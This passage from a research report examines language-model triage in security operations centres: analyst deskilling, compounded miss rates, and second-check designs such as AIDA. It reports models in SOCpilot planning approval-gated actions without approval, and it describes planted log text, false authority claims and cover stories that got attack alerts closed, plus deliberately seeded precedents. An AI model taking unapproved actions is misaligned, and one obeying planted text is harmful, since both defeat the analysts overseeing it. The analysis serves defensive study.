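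In the South Florida logs, the university's agent put a verdict in every draft, whereas eSentire analysts got one mainly by asking for it, which they did in about 4% of queries. With the agent, even an analyst who prefers to decide alone reads the model's conclusion, often before looking at the evidence. How analysts used chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent will influence them.

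The interviewees preferred cautious models, but in the logs, analysts often overrode a cautious one. The South Florida agent called 70 of the 108 tickets uncertain or malicious, and analysts changed 33 of those 70 to harmless. They may have been right every time, but a model's caution prevents a silent error only if the analyst acts on it. If most of its warnings turn out to be false alarms, analysts will learn to delete them.

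Interviewees also described human review as a safeguard. In South Florida, analysts changed just over half of the agent's 70 uncertain and malicious verdicts and none of its 38 harmless ones. Good analysts would produce some of this imbalance when reviewing an agent that raises too many alarms. The same pattern would also appear if analysts checked the uncertain and malicious verdicts carefully but accepted the harmless ones with little checking. Records of which evidence they opened, and for how long, could help separate the two explanations.

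These comparisons span different organizations, models and years, so they can't show that any one person's behavior differs from their account of it. A study planned by CSIRO, whose researchers worked on the eSentire study, may come closer by comparing analysts' accounts of using GPT-4 with two years of logs.

### Outcomes the field studies didn't measure

None of these studies of logged work measured the miss rate. The closest measures each leave out the errors that matter most:

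| Study | Closest measure of error | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Banstola and colleagues, 2026 | Analysts' changes to the agent's verdicts | Attacks that both the agent and the analyst judged harmless |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Signs that a wrong answer made someone stop using GPT-4 | Wrong answers that the analyst believed |
| Bono and colleagues, 2024 | None, since the study measured only speed | All wrong closures |
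| Bono and colleagues, 2025 | Reopened incidents | Attacks that nobody discovered after closure |

The studies also didn't measure closure reliability, and they can't show whether a SOC misses more or fewer attacks after it adopts a model. That would require both the miss rate after adoption and the analysts' miss rate before it, which a SOC may never have measured.

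## Loss of analyst skill and how it combines with over-reliance and attack

To catch a model's mistake, a reviewer has to know how to investigate an alert without the model. Regular use of a model could lead to deskilling. Experienced analysts could lose this ability through lack of practice, and new analysts might never acquire it, because they have traditionally learned the job by doing first-tier triage.

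Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws a similar line between using existing skill and forming new skill. Fan defines skill as what a person can do with the tool removed, including after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. The effect of using AI is then

change in skill = unaided performance after a period of use − unaided performance before it

People's work can improve with AI while their own skill declines. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. Their scores with the AI also overestimated how well they would do alone. A SOC's usual statistics, such as tickets closed per hour, could mislead managers about analysts' skill because they measure the analyst and the model together.

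### SOC analysts' unaided skill

No published study appears to have tested whether working SOC analysts get worse at triage after months of using a language model. The field studies recorded how analysts worked with a model but didn't test them without it. Within months, one analyst in the study by Banstola and colleagues had stopped working tickets without the agent, but the effect on that analyst's skill is unknown.

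The closest security experiment found improvement rather than a loss of skill. In the phishing part of the study by Tariq and colleagues, 34 people judged three emails with a model and three alone, in random order. Scores rose during the session even for people who started with the model and finished without it, and the researchers suggest that models could help train people. But no group worked alone throughout, so practice could explain the improvement. Few of the participants were security specialists, and the half-hour session was too short to show what happens over a year.

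### Training and entry-level hiring

Practitioners expect skills to decline. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* compared triage to reading a paper map, which few people can still do, and predicted that SOCs would eventually be unable to work without models. Participants also said that less experienced analysts trust a model's suggestions more. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, in which case the analysts it helps most are also the least able to check it.

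Some of the same SOCs already train people with models. A company with more than 150,000 employees uses one to create exercises for new staff, sorted by topic and skill level, and awards badges to those who pass. Its head of security said onboarding had become much faster. In another SOC, junior analysts consult a searchable knowledge base instead of asking senior colleagues. This saves the seniors time but gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

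The head of security also liked having the SIEM write search queries, "because I don't need any technical knowledge". If a query searches the wrong log and finds nothing, an analyst who can't read the query is unlikely to notice the mistake.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that automating ticket triage and log analysis would eliminate the work that trains future experts. It adds that a deskilled operator may be unable to step in when an attacker manipulates the AI. The argument is plausible, but it relies on studies from other fields.

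Entry-level jobs may be at risk, judging by employment figures from software development. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022. Employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. These figures don't prove that AI caused the change, and hiring in security may have changed differently. If SOCs did cut junior jobs, safety would suffer later, when today's senior analysts leave and too few people have the experience to replace them.

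### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those in the three months after.

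The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about a fifth of the original rate. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in medicine.

Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

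The paper's own figures give further reasons for caution:

- With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. Something other than lost skill, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered both rates.
- About two-thirds of the drop came from five of the 19 doctors, the women in the group, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Part of that fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.
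- The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, although these were too rare to rule out a sizable loss.

However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. After adjusting for differences between patients, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection. In a reply to critics, they described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorously designed trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

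### A Norwegian trial and the comparison with SOCs

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

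| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the tool. Their detection rate afterwards was not significantly higher than before, and a different mix of patients in the last phase may have influenced it. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill, since experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24%.

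Both studies may be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear after people stop using the tool. A SOC is more like the Polish centers, since its analysts would keep using the model and work without it only during an outage or when reviewing a case independently.

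The decline could come from a change in how people search. An eye-tracking study found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. An analyst used to receiving a finished draft might also search less.

The Polish result makes a loss of skill among analysts plausible, but it's hard to say whether the effect in a SOC would be larger or smaller. It could be larger because a triage agent can take over the whole investigation, while the endoscopists still performed every procedure themselves and lost practice only in spotting growths. But triage depends less on rapid visual search than on reasoning and knowledge of the organization, which may fade more slowly.

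Accounting is a closer comparison in some ways. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Losing some skills may be acceptable. In their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that once a tool reliably handles one part of the work, doctors may simply move their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it.

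### Models as tutors

A model can also help people learn, depending on what it does for them. Fan's review and the Scientific American article describe several trials that tested people without AI afterwards:

| Participants | Help from AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school math students | GPT-4 with no restrictions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Students in the same trial | GPT-4 limited to hints | No detectable difference |
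| 52 software engineers | Coding assistant | Average quiz score of 50%, compared with 67% |
| 211 people in a supervised test | AI assistant | Scores higher by 0.27 standard deviations |

The engineers' result is the most worrying for triage because those with the assistant did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, and a reviewer's job is to find errors in a model's work. In the last trial, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

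A SOC could apply this by having a junior analyst write a verdict and then asking the model to criticize it. *EduSOC* (2026) describes a simulated SOC in which students investigate alerts and AI systems play the incident responders. Fifty university students reported more confidence in their SOC skills afterwards, but the study did not establish whether they had become more competent. In endoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, although it looked back at the records of only six people.

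It's also easy to exaggerate how much first-tier work teaches. An analyst probably learns nothing from closing their hundredth alert about a scheduled scan. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the work as monotonous and stressful, which it says contributes to burnout and high turnover. When an analyst quits after a year, the SOC loses that experience, so a model that makes the job bearable could increase the SOC's overall skill by reducing turnover.

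Some repetitive triage is useful because analysts learn what normal activity looks like in their network by closing harmless alerts. They need that knowledge to recognize an attack that looks almost normal. A SOC could let the model handle the alerts that junior analysts have already mastered and keep giving them unfamiliar ones. That would preserve most of the training, but the model would save less time.

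### How the failures multiply

An attack passes unnoticed if the model closes the resulting alert and the reviewer agrees. The chance of this is the model's miss rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on attacks the model missed.

Suppose the model misses 20% of attacks. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts without AI missed 17% of the emails used to test the effect of wrong verdicts. If an independent reviewer missed the same share of the attacks the model missed, 20% × 17% = 3.4% of all attacks would get past both. Analysts who saw the AI's wrong verdict missed 46%, which would raise the total to 9.2%. If planted text also raised the model's miss rate to 68%, as false claims of authority did in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, and analysts still missed 46% of those attacks, about 31% of all attacks would get past both the model and the analyst.

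If reviewers lost some skill and caught a fifth fewer attacks, similar to the drop in the Polish study, an independent reviewer would catch 66.4% instead of 83%, and one who sees the verdict would catch 43.2% instead of 54%.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's miss rate | Attacks that pass if the model misses 20% | Attacks that pass if the model misses 68% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 17% | 3.4% | 11.6% |
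| Independent, less skilled | 33.6% | 6.7% | 22.8% |
| Sees the verdict | 46% | 9.2% | 31.3% |
| Sees the verdict, less skilled | 56.8% | 11.4% | 38.6% |

In this example, the worst combination lets through about 11 times as many attacks as the best. When skill declines, an independent reviewer misses roughly twice as many attacks, while a reviewer who sees the model's verdict misses only about a quarter more. Independent review otherwise works best, but loss of skill harms it most.

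These numbers illustrate how the problems combine and don't estimate the miss rate of any SOC. The reviewers' rates come from phishing emails, the 68% from a small 2024 model that labeled artificial log entries and had no defenses, and the decline in skill from doctors performing colonoscopies. Nobody has measured all three on the same alerts.

The true combined effect could be better or worse than the table assumes. If reviewers who read the original log notice the planted text and become suspicious, fewer than 31% of attacks would pass. But analysts who lose skill might also defer to the model more, which would make the loss larger. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers far more often than very experienced ones.

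### Attackers choose the cases

The 3.4% figure also depends on attacks that fool the model being no harder than average for the reviewer to catch. In practice, the model and the reviewer are likely to miss the same attacks. With miss rates of 20% and 17%, the share of attacks that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 17%.

Suppose there are two kinds of attack, and the reviewer never sees the model's verdict:

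| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by the model | Missed by the reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conspicuous | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Resembles routine work | 20% | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| All attacks | 100% | 20% | 17% | 6.2% |

The overall miss rates are the same as before, but 6.2% of attacks now pass instead of 3.4%. An attacker who uses only the second kind has a 27% chance of getting past both. The SOC would not discover this by testing on the original mixture unless it reported results for the two kinds separately.

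Attackers have ways to find cases that both the model and the analyst will miss. They can often test their methods on a commercial model before an attack, and they can guess what a person will dismiss. A valid signature from a known supplier, as in the 3CX case, would make both more likely to dismiss an alert. At the university in South Florida, an intruder's Cloudflare tunnel could pass for a student project.

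Deskilling makes this worse if analysts mainly review what the model escalates, because they get very little practice with the attacks it misses. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build skill with AI, observes that losing routine skills seems harmless if the tool is always available and reliable. An attacker can try to undermine both conditions by looking for the tool's weak points or knocking it offline. If the tool went offline, analysts would face the full queue with less practice at working alone.

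### Wrong closures reused as precedents

A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggested that a model could compare each alert with past ones and recommend what analysts did before. Participants considered the idea feasible and valuable, but none reported having such a system. Such a system would also supply some of the local knowledge that models often lack.

But the records also contain missed attacks labeled as harmless. The error could spread as follows:

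1. An intruder uses a remote-access tool, and the model and the reviewer both judge the alert harmless.
2. The SOC stores the closed ticket with the reason for the verdict.
3. The intruder uses the tool again, and the software retrieves the old ticket because the two alerts look alike.
4. The model cites the ticket as evidence that the activity is normal, and the reviewer sees a verdict that a colleague has apparently confirmed.
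5. The next search finds two such tickets.

This requires no retraining, so a mistake can affect the next verdict within minutes. Suppose an intrusion raises three alerts, each with an independent 9.2% chance of getting past both the model and the reviewer. All three would get past about once in 1,300 intrusions. If closing the first alert raised the chance for each later one to 80%, all three would get past about once in 17 intrusions. The 80% is invented, but the example shows how a precedent can cancel the protection of having several alerts.

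An attacker could also create precedents on purpose. Someone with access to an ordinary account could use a remote-access tool harmlessly for weeks, let the SOC close the alerts correctly, and then use the same tool to steal data.

Reviewers who have lost investigative skill would be especially likely to accept a wrong verdict from an old ticket, because accepting it is easier than reinvestigating. The software could limit the problem by showing how each past verdict was reached and by excluding tickets closed without independent investigation. When a SOC discovers a missed attack, it would also need to find and reopen every ticket that relied on the mistaken verdict.

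### A study that could measure the interaction

Two planned studies cover parts of the problem. *Automated but Atrophied?* (2025) proposed to compare students who over-rely on AI with experts in a cyber defense exercise, mostly through interviews, surveys and observation. Chowdhury and Tanvir outlined an experiment to test whether better confidence displays improve triage by 40 students and practitioners. Neither plan appears to include repeated tests of unaided skill in a working SOC.

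A study of how skill loss, over-reliance and attack combine would have to follow analysts for about a year. Researchers would first test new and experienced analysts without a model, using staged attacks mixed with harmless alerts. They would then randomly assign the analysts to work without a model, with the model's verdict shown from the start, or with the verdict shown only after they had given their own.

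Every few months, each analyst would take two more tests on new alerts. They would take one without the model, to measure any change in skill. In the other, they would work in their assigned way and face attacks that the model had actually missed, some with planted text and some without. Researchers would run both tests on a copy of the SOC's systems, so that no planted text reached the real ones. In part of the second test, the model could also retrieve old tickets, including a few wrong closures, to show how much precedents matter.

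The main result would be the share of attacks that both the model and the analyst miss. Researchers could compare this share with the product of the two miss rates to see whether the model and analyst fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. They could also check whether the analysts who lost the most skill accepted the most wrong verdicts from the model.

Each group in the study would have to judge about 100 attacks for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 17% to 34%, and close to 1,000 for a rise to 22%. Both numbers grow when the same analyst judges many attacks. A single SOC probably has too few analysts for this, so several would have to take part and agree to let some of their staff work without the model for a year.

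## Second checks before an alert is closed

A SOC can check a model's verdict before closing an alert. The same model can assess the alert again, another model can review the verdict, or software can apply a fixed rule. The check prevents a silent error only when it stops a wrong closure, and every harmless alert it keeps open takes some of an analyst's time.

### When a model reviews its own verdict

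In two of the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 reviewed its own verdict within the same conversation. Tsegai and colleagues compared the verdicts before and after the review. Some of the counts below are calculated from their F1 scores.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Right verdicts made wrong | 79 | 132 |
| Attack alerts missed before review | 109 | 104 |
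| Attack alerts missed after review | 115 | 158 |
| Harmless alerts escalated before review | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless alerts escalated after review | 65 | 69 |

Self-Refine mostly made the model more likely to escalate alerts. It changed 73 closures to escalations, but most of those alerts were harmless. It also closed some alerts about real attacks that the model had initially marked for escalation.

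Chain-of-Verification did more damage, raising the number of missed attacks by half. A SOC would have had trouble noticing, because the model escalated 137 alerts before the review and 136 after it, which would have left the analysts' queue almost the same length.

In 74 of the 95 reversals in Self-Refine, the model had retrieved no new records. It changed its answer by reinterpreting evidence it already had when asked for a review, so it had no better grounds for the new answer than for the old one.

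### How AIDA reviews a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid this problem. It splits the work among three agents that run on the same model, plus ordinary software that does the searching:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and records the result in a ledger. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed, and no agent can change or delete an entry.
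3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it has to commit with what it has.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing information that could change it. It can't run searches itself.
5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or sends the Strategist back to find something specific. In the third round it has to decide.

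The Judge applies a higher standard to closing an alert than to escalating it. Escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. An alert can be closed only with evidence of a harmless explanation or after an investigation thorough enough to justify stopping, so a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

In one case, the alert reported a successful login to an employee's email account. The Strategist found seven logins from one internal address within three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that a script was using the account. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program produces the same pattern when it reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert. But an intruder using a stolen password from a compromised office computer could leave the same records, so the closure also relied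 on such intruders being rare.

### What the Judge changed

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, while the best of the five approaches missed 40.4%. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, and AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Only 12 of those 230 alerts were harmless.

The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. It therefore caught no attack that the Strategist had missed. The Strategist had flagged all 218 attacks that AIDA caught, and the Judge approved its incorrect proposals to close the other seven.

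Every investigation also ended in the first round, so the Judge's ability to request more evidence did not affect the result. That ability should be the main protection against closing an alert too early.

Tsegai and colleagues tested the components on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks:

| Agents | Attacks missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
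| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system missed as many attacks as the Strategist alone and used more than five times as many tokens. Its F1 score was higher by 0.035, but the confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.093, so the difference could be due to chance. The only clear effect came from removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide. False alarms rose from one to nine, so an agent whose job is to find fault probably shouldn't make the final decision.

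### Where the improvement probably came from

The Strategist alone missed only 7.4% of attacks on the smaller sample, so most of AIDA's improvement came before any second check. The most likely cause is the Strategist's instructions about empty searches and wrong closures.

The Strategist also searched better. Between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one empty search under the five original approaches, compared with ten under AIDA. AIDA missed four of those ten attacks and three of the other 215. It also made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the original approaches made about the same number before either decision.

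All four versions in the component tests had the Executor and the ledger, so these results don't show how much the instructions help on their own. Giving Direct-Prompt the Strategist's instructions and changing nothing else would test this. If its miss rate fell to around 7%, a SOC could get most of AIDA's benefit by rewriting a prompt.

The 3.1% figure also depends heavily on the web scans that dominate ALERT-BENCH. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from page guessing and WordPress scanning but only one of the other five, missing all three service scans and one of the two cases where the intruder gained administrator rights. In three of its seven misses, the log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. A reviewer could not tell from such a line alone whether it came from an attack and would need evidence from elsewhere.

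A second test used another staged intrusion from the same collection, with password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and escalated two of 317 harmless ones. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, and the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the closure. A search for the attacker's other requests could have revealed a long series of guesses, but the reviewers had only the evidence that the Strategist had collected.

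Extra rounds can help or hurt, depending on the model. With the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, they corrected 7 wrong verdicts and made no correct verdicts wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct verdicts wrong.

### Escalating whenever any approach does

A simpler check is to run several investigations and escalate the alert if any of them raises an alarm. The results for the five original approaches show what this would have done:

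| Rule | Attacks missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Review load |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt alone | 91 | 1 | 10.8% |
| Escalate if any of the five does | 26 | 143 | 27.4% |
| Escalate only if all five do | 193 | 0 | 2.6% |

Escalating on any alarm would catch 199 attacks instead of 134, but would also send 143 harmless alerts to analysts. AIDA caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five approaches closed, so most of those were detectable.

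The two self-review approaches, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, raised 134 of the five approaches' 153 false alarms, counting each approach separately. A SOC that combined only the other three would have at most 19 false alarms. It would catch at least the 134 attacks that Direct-Prompt caught, but the published results don't show how many more.

A majority vote works against a SOC here, because two careless investigations are enough to close an alert that a third rightly flagged. Self-Consistency, which took a vote among three ReAct investigations, missed six more attacks than a single ReAct investigation did.

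*CORTEX* follows the cautious rule and escalates an alert if any one of its investigations results in a decision to escalate. It can run several kinds of investigation on the same alert, such as one into a login and another into a change of access rights. It had fewer false alarms than a single agent, probably because each investigation has its own criteria for escalation. For example, two logins count as impossible travel only if they are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time. The whole system used 5.7 times as many tokens as the single agent.

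### Fixed rules on what a model may close

A software rule can also keep an alert open, whatever the model's verdict. Canale tested such a rule on Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which could close an alert only if it rated its confidence in its verdict at 0.9 or higher and the detection software had scored the risk below 0.9.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack alerts closed (of 59) | 31 | 17 |
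| Attacks with no alert left (of 39) | 17 | 11 |
| False alarms per day | 2.7 | 7.3 |

The rule caught six attacks in a day and a half that would otherwise have been missed. At $25 a review, the extra false alarms cost $115 a day, or about $29 for each additional attack caught. But Canale's simulated company faces around 49 attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and false alarms equally common, each additional catch would cost about $2,900, which is still cheap if a miss costs $100,000.

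The confidence requirement works only if the model states lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Canale's own trained model, Qwen3-4B, stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the requirement never blocked anything. In the improved design, one version of this model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

The rule also gave partial protection against an attacker who kept rewriting a cover story, such as a claim that engineers had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent fix. Within eight attempts, the attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated without the rule, and 30% with it.

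*StateFence* (2026) uses rules that set a minimum severity. For example, an alert becomes critical if trusted evidence mentions both a global administrator and impossible travel, and any of the evidence mentions permission to read mail or files. Since the rule only checks whether certain words are present, text that an attacker plants can't switch it off. But each rule covers only the situation it describes, and a log that used another name for the same role wouldn't match.

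Any fixed rule has trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied systems in which a fast model screens web requests and only those it escalates get a closer look. They left one family of attacks at a time out of the fast model's training data. ModernBERT, a small trained classifier, then gave 37% to 60% of the requests in one left-out family less than a 5% chance of being attacks. With a public set of attack signatures in front of the model, the system escalated at least 89% of every left-out family. It escalated only 73% of 423 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026.

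### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

A SOC could write its closure rules into the model's instructions instead of enforcing them in software. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on response plans, which list what to do about a confirmed incident. It didn't test closures, but the comparison is still useful.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 received the records of 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC and chose from five actions. Two of these, disconnecting a machine from the network and restoring one, needed approval. The table shows how often a plan included either of them without approval.

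| Model | Rules not in the prompt | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model far worse and the other slightly better. Barbieri and colleagues then ran all the plans through a program that deletes unapproved actions. It removed 466 actions, and the plans still covered as many of the steps that human analysts had taken as before.

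The program was bound to remove the violations, since that is all it does. The more important finding is that nobody could have predicted how the written rules would affect each model without testing them. A requirement that should never fail should be enforced in software. Instructions can still be used to improve a model's judgment, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails. That was their purpose in AIDA, where they probably produced most of the benefit.

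### Requiring evidence for a closure

The simplest such requirement for closing an alert is that at least one search must have returned a record. The ALERT-BENCH results suggest that if software had sent every closure without records to an analyst, the average miss rate of the five approaches would have fallen from 54% to 35%, and the share of harmless alerts escalated would have risen from 3% to 21%.

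The rule would take a lot of analysts' time in a SOC where nearly all alerts are harmless. It would take less if the software first had the model search a wider time window or another log, and called an analyst only if that search also failed.

*CORTEX* includes "Undetermined", which it defines as insufficient evidence, among its four categories for alerts that need no action. Unless the SOC handles that category separately, alerts the system couldn't resolve end up alongside those it classified as harmless.

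A stricter rule would make the model cite evidence for each claim, so that software could confirm that the cited records exist. AIDA's Adversary similarly checks the Strategist's claims against the ledger. This catches invented evidence but not a bad conclusion from real evidence. The Gemini models that Canale tested cited only real events, so all their wrong closures would have passed this check. When the alert came from a real attack, more than half of the events they cited were the attacker's actions.

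Citations can still save reviewers time, as the screenshots did in South Florida. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models to justify each verdict in three to five short points. They kept the reasoning steps that most affected the model's probability of giving the correct label. The models were 4.1 percentage points more accurate than with longer reasoning, and they answered faster. Neither result shows whether an analyst who read the points would notice a wrong closure.

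A useful rule for closing alerts would therefore require more than a citation. It could require a harmless explanation based on a record that an attacker can't edit, such as the company's inventory of machines, and a list of the logs and time periods searched. No published test appears to have measured how many attacks such a rule would stop from being dismissed, or how many harmless alerts it would keep open.

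### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model is useful only if it catches attacks the first one misses. Running the same model twice may add little. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which two copies of one model worked on a task in turn. In 90% of the cases where at least one copy failed, both did. If two copies of a triage model each missed 20% of attacks and their errors overlapped that much, both would miss 18.9% of attacks, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

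Asking the same model again helps if its answers vary. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran an automated search for rewordings that would get attacks past Jev, a fast model from TypeSafe, and succeeded with 43% of the attacks. When they submitted the same requests again, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. Cloudflare's Clef always repeated its first answer, so asking it again would not have helped.

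Hiding the first agent's reasoning, as AIDA does, may not make the reviewer much more independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that models found when they reviewed the same material. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, and giving the model a different context made no clear difference. Different models shared 37% to 46%. Some of that gap could arise because one model found fewer problems. The material also wasn't security alerts.

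Different models still tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that better models won't automatically make better cross-checks, although the result doesn't translate directly to triage, where two models that both miss an attack necessarily give the same wrong answer.

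In AIDA's smaller sample of 300 alerts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B each missed four of the 54 attacks and raised one false alarm. Their verdicts differed on only two alerts, so they shared at least three of their four misses. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be about 0.3. Both models used the same instructions and search tools, and some of the alerts were inherently ambiguous, so the models themselves may not be the main cause of the overlap.

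A shared mistake is especially dangerous if analysts see only the alerts on which two systems disagree. McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harnessing Disagreement*, using two older kinds of classifier on 82,332 network records. Each classifier was wrong on about 19% to 20% of the records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent.

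McDonnell and colleagues describe a system that uses the more severe rating when its two classifiers disagree. This rule more than halved dangerous under-ratings, where the system rated an event as less severe than it was, from about 3,950 when the two answers were averaged to 1,793. In 90.6% of the under-ratings that remained, the classifiers had agreed on the wrong rating.

They also found that a stronger classifier could make the combination less safe. Enlarging one of the two raised its accuracy slightly, but it disagreed with the other less often, and the share of under-ratings rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. Having people review the cases that both classifiers labeled normal with low confidence lowered that share to 1.70%, assuming the reviewers were always right. This added 6.8% of all records to their workload.

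Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A second model from a different vendor may still resemble the first, because both products may run on the same underlying model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence for each pair of systems. A SOC could do this by running both systems on the same staged attacks and counting how many both close.

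### What the checks catch and what they cost

The designs tested on ALERT-BENCH are the easiest to compare because they classified the same alerts. The table applies their error rates to the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks. The SOC's analysts can review 120 alerts, choose at random if there are more, and recognize 80% of the attacks among the alerts they open.

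| Design | Attacks escalated (of 10) | Needless escalations | Attacks the analysts find |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | 6.0 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Any of the five approaches | 8.8 | 1,398 | 0.6 |
| AIDA's Strategist, without the Judge's reversals | 9.7 | 420 | 2.2 |
| Full AIDA | 9.7 | 117 | 7.3 |

Escalating on any alarm performs worst, even though it catches far more attacks than Direct-Prompt, because the analysts can open fewer than one in ten of the escalated alerts.

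The Judge also looks more useful in the table. It rescued no attack directly, but by removing false alarms it would let analysts reach more of the attacks the Strategist had flagged. A SOC with spare analyst time would not see this benefit.

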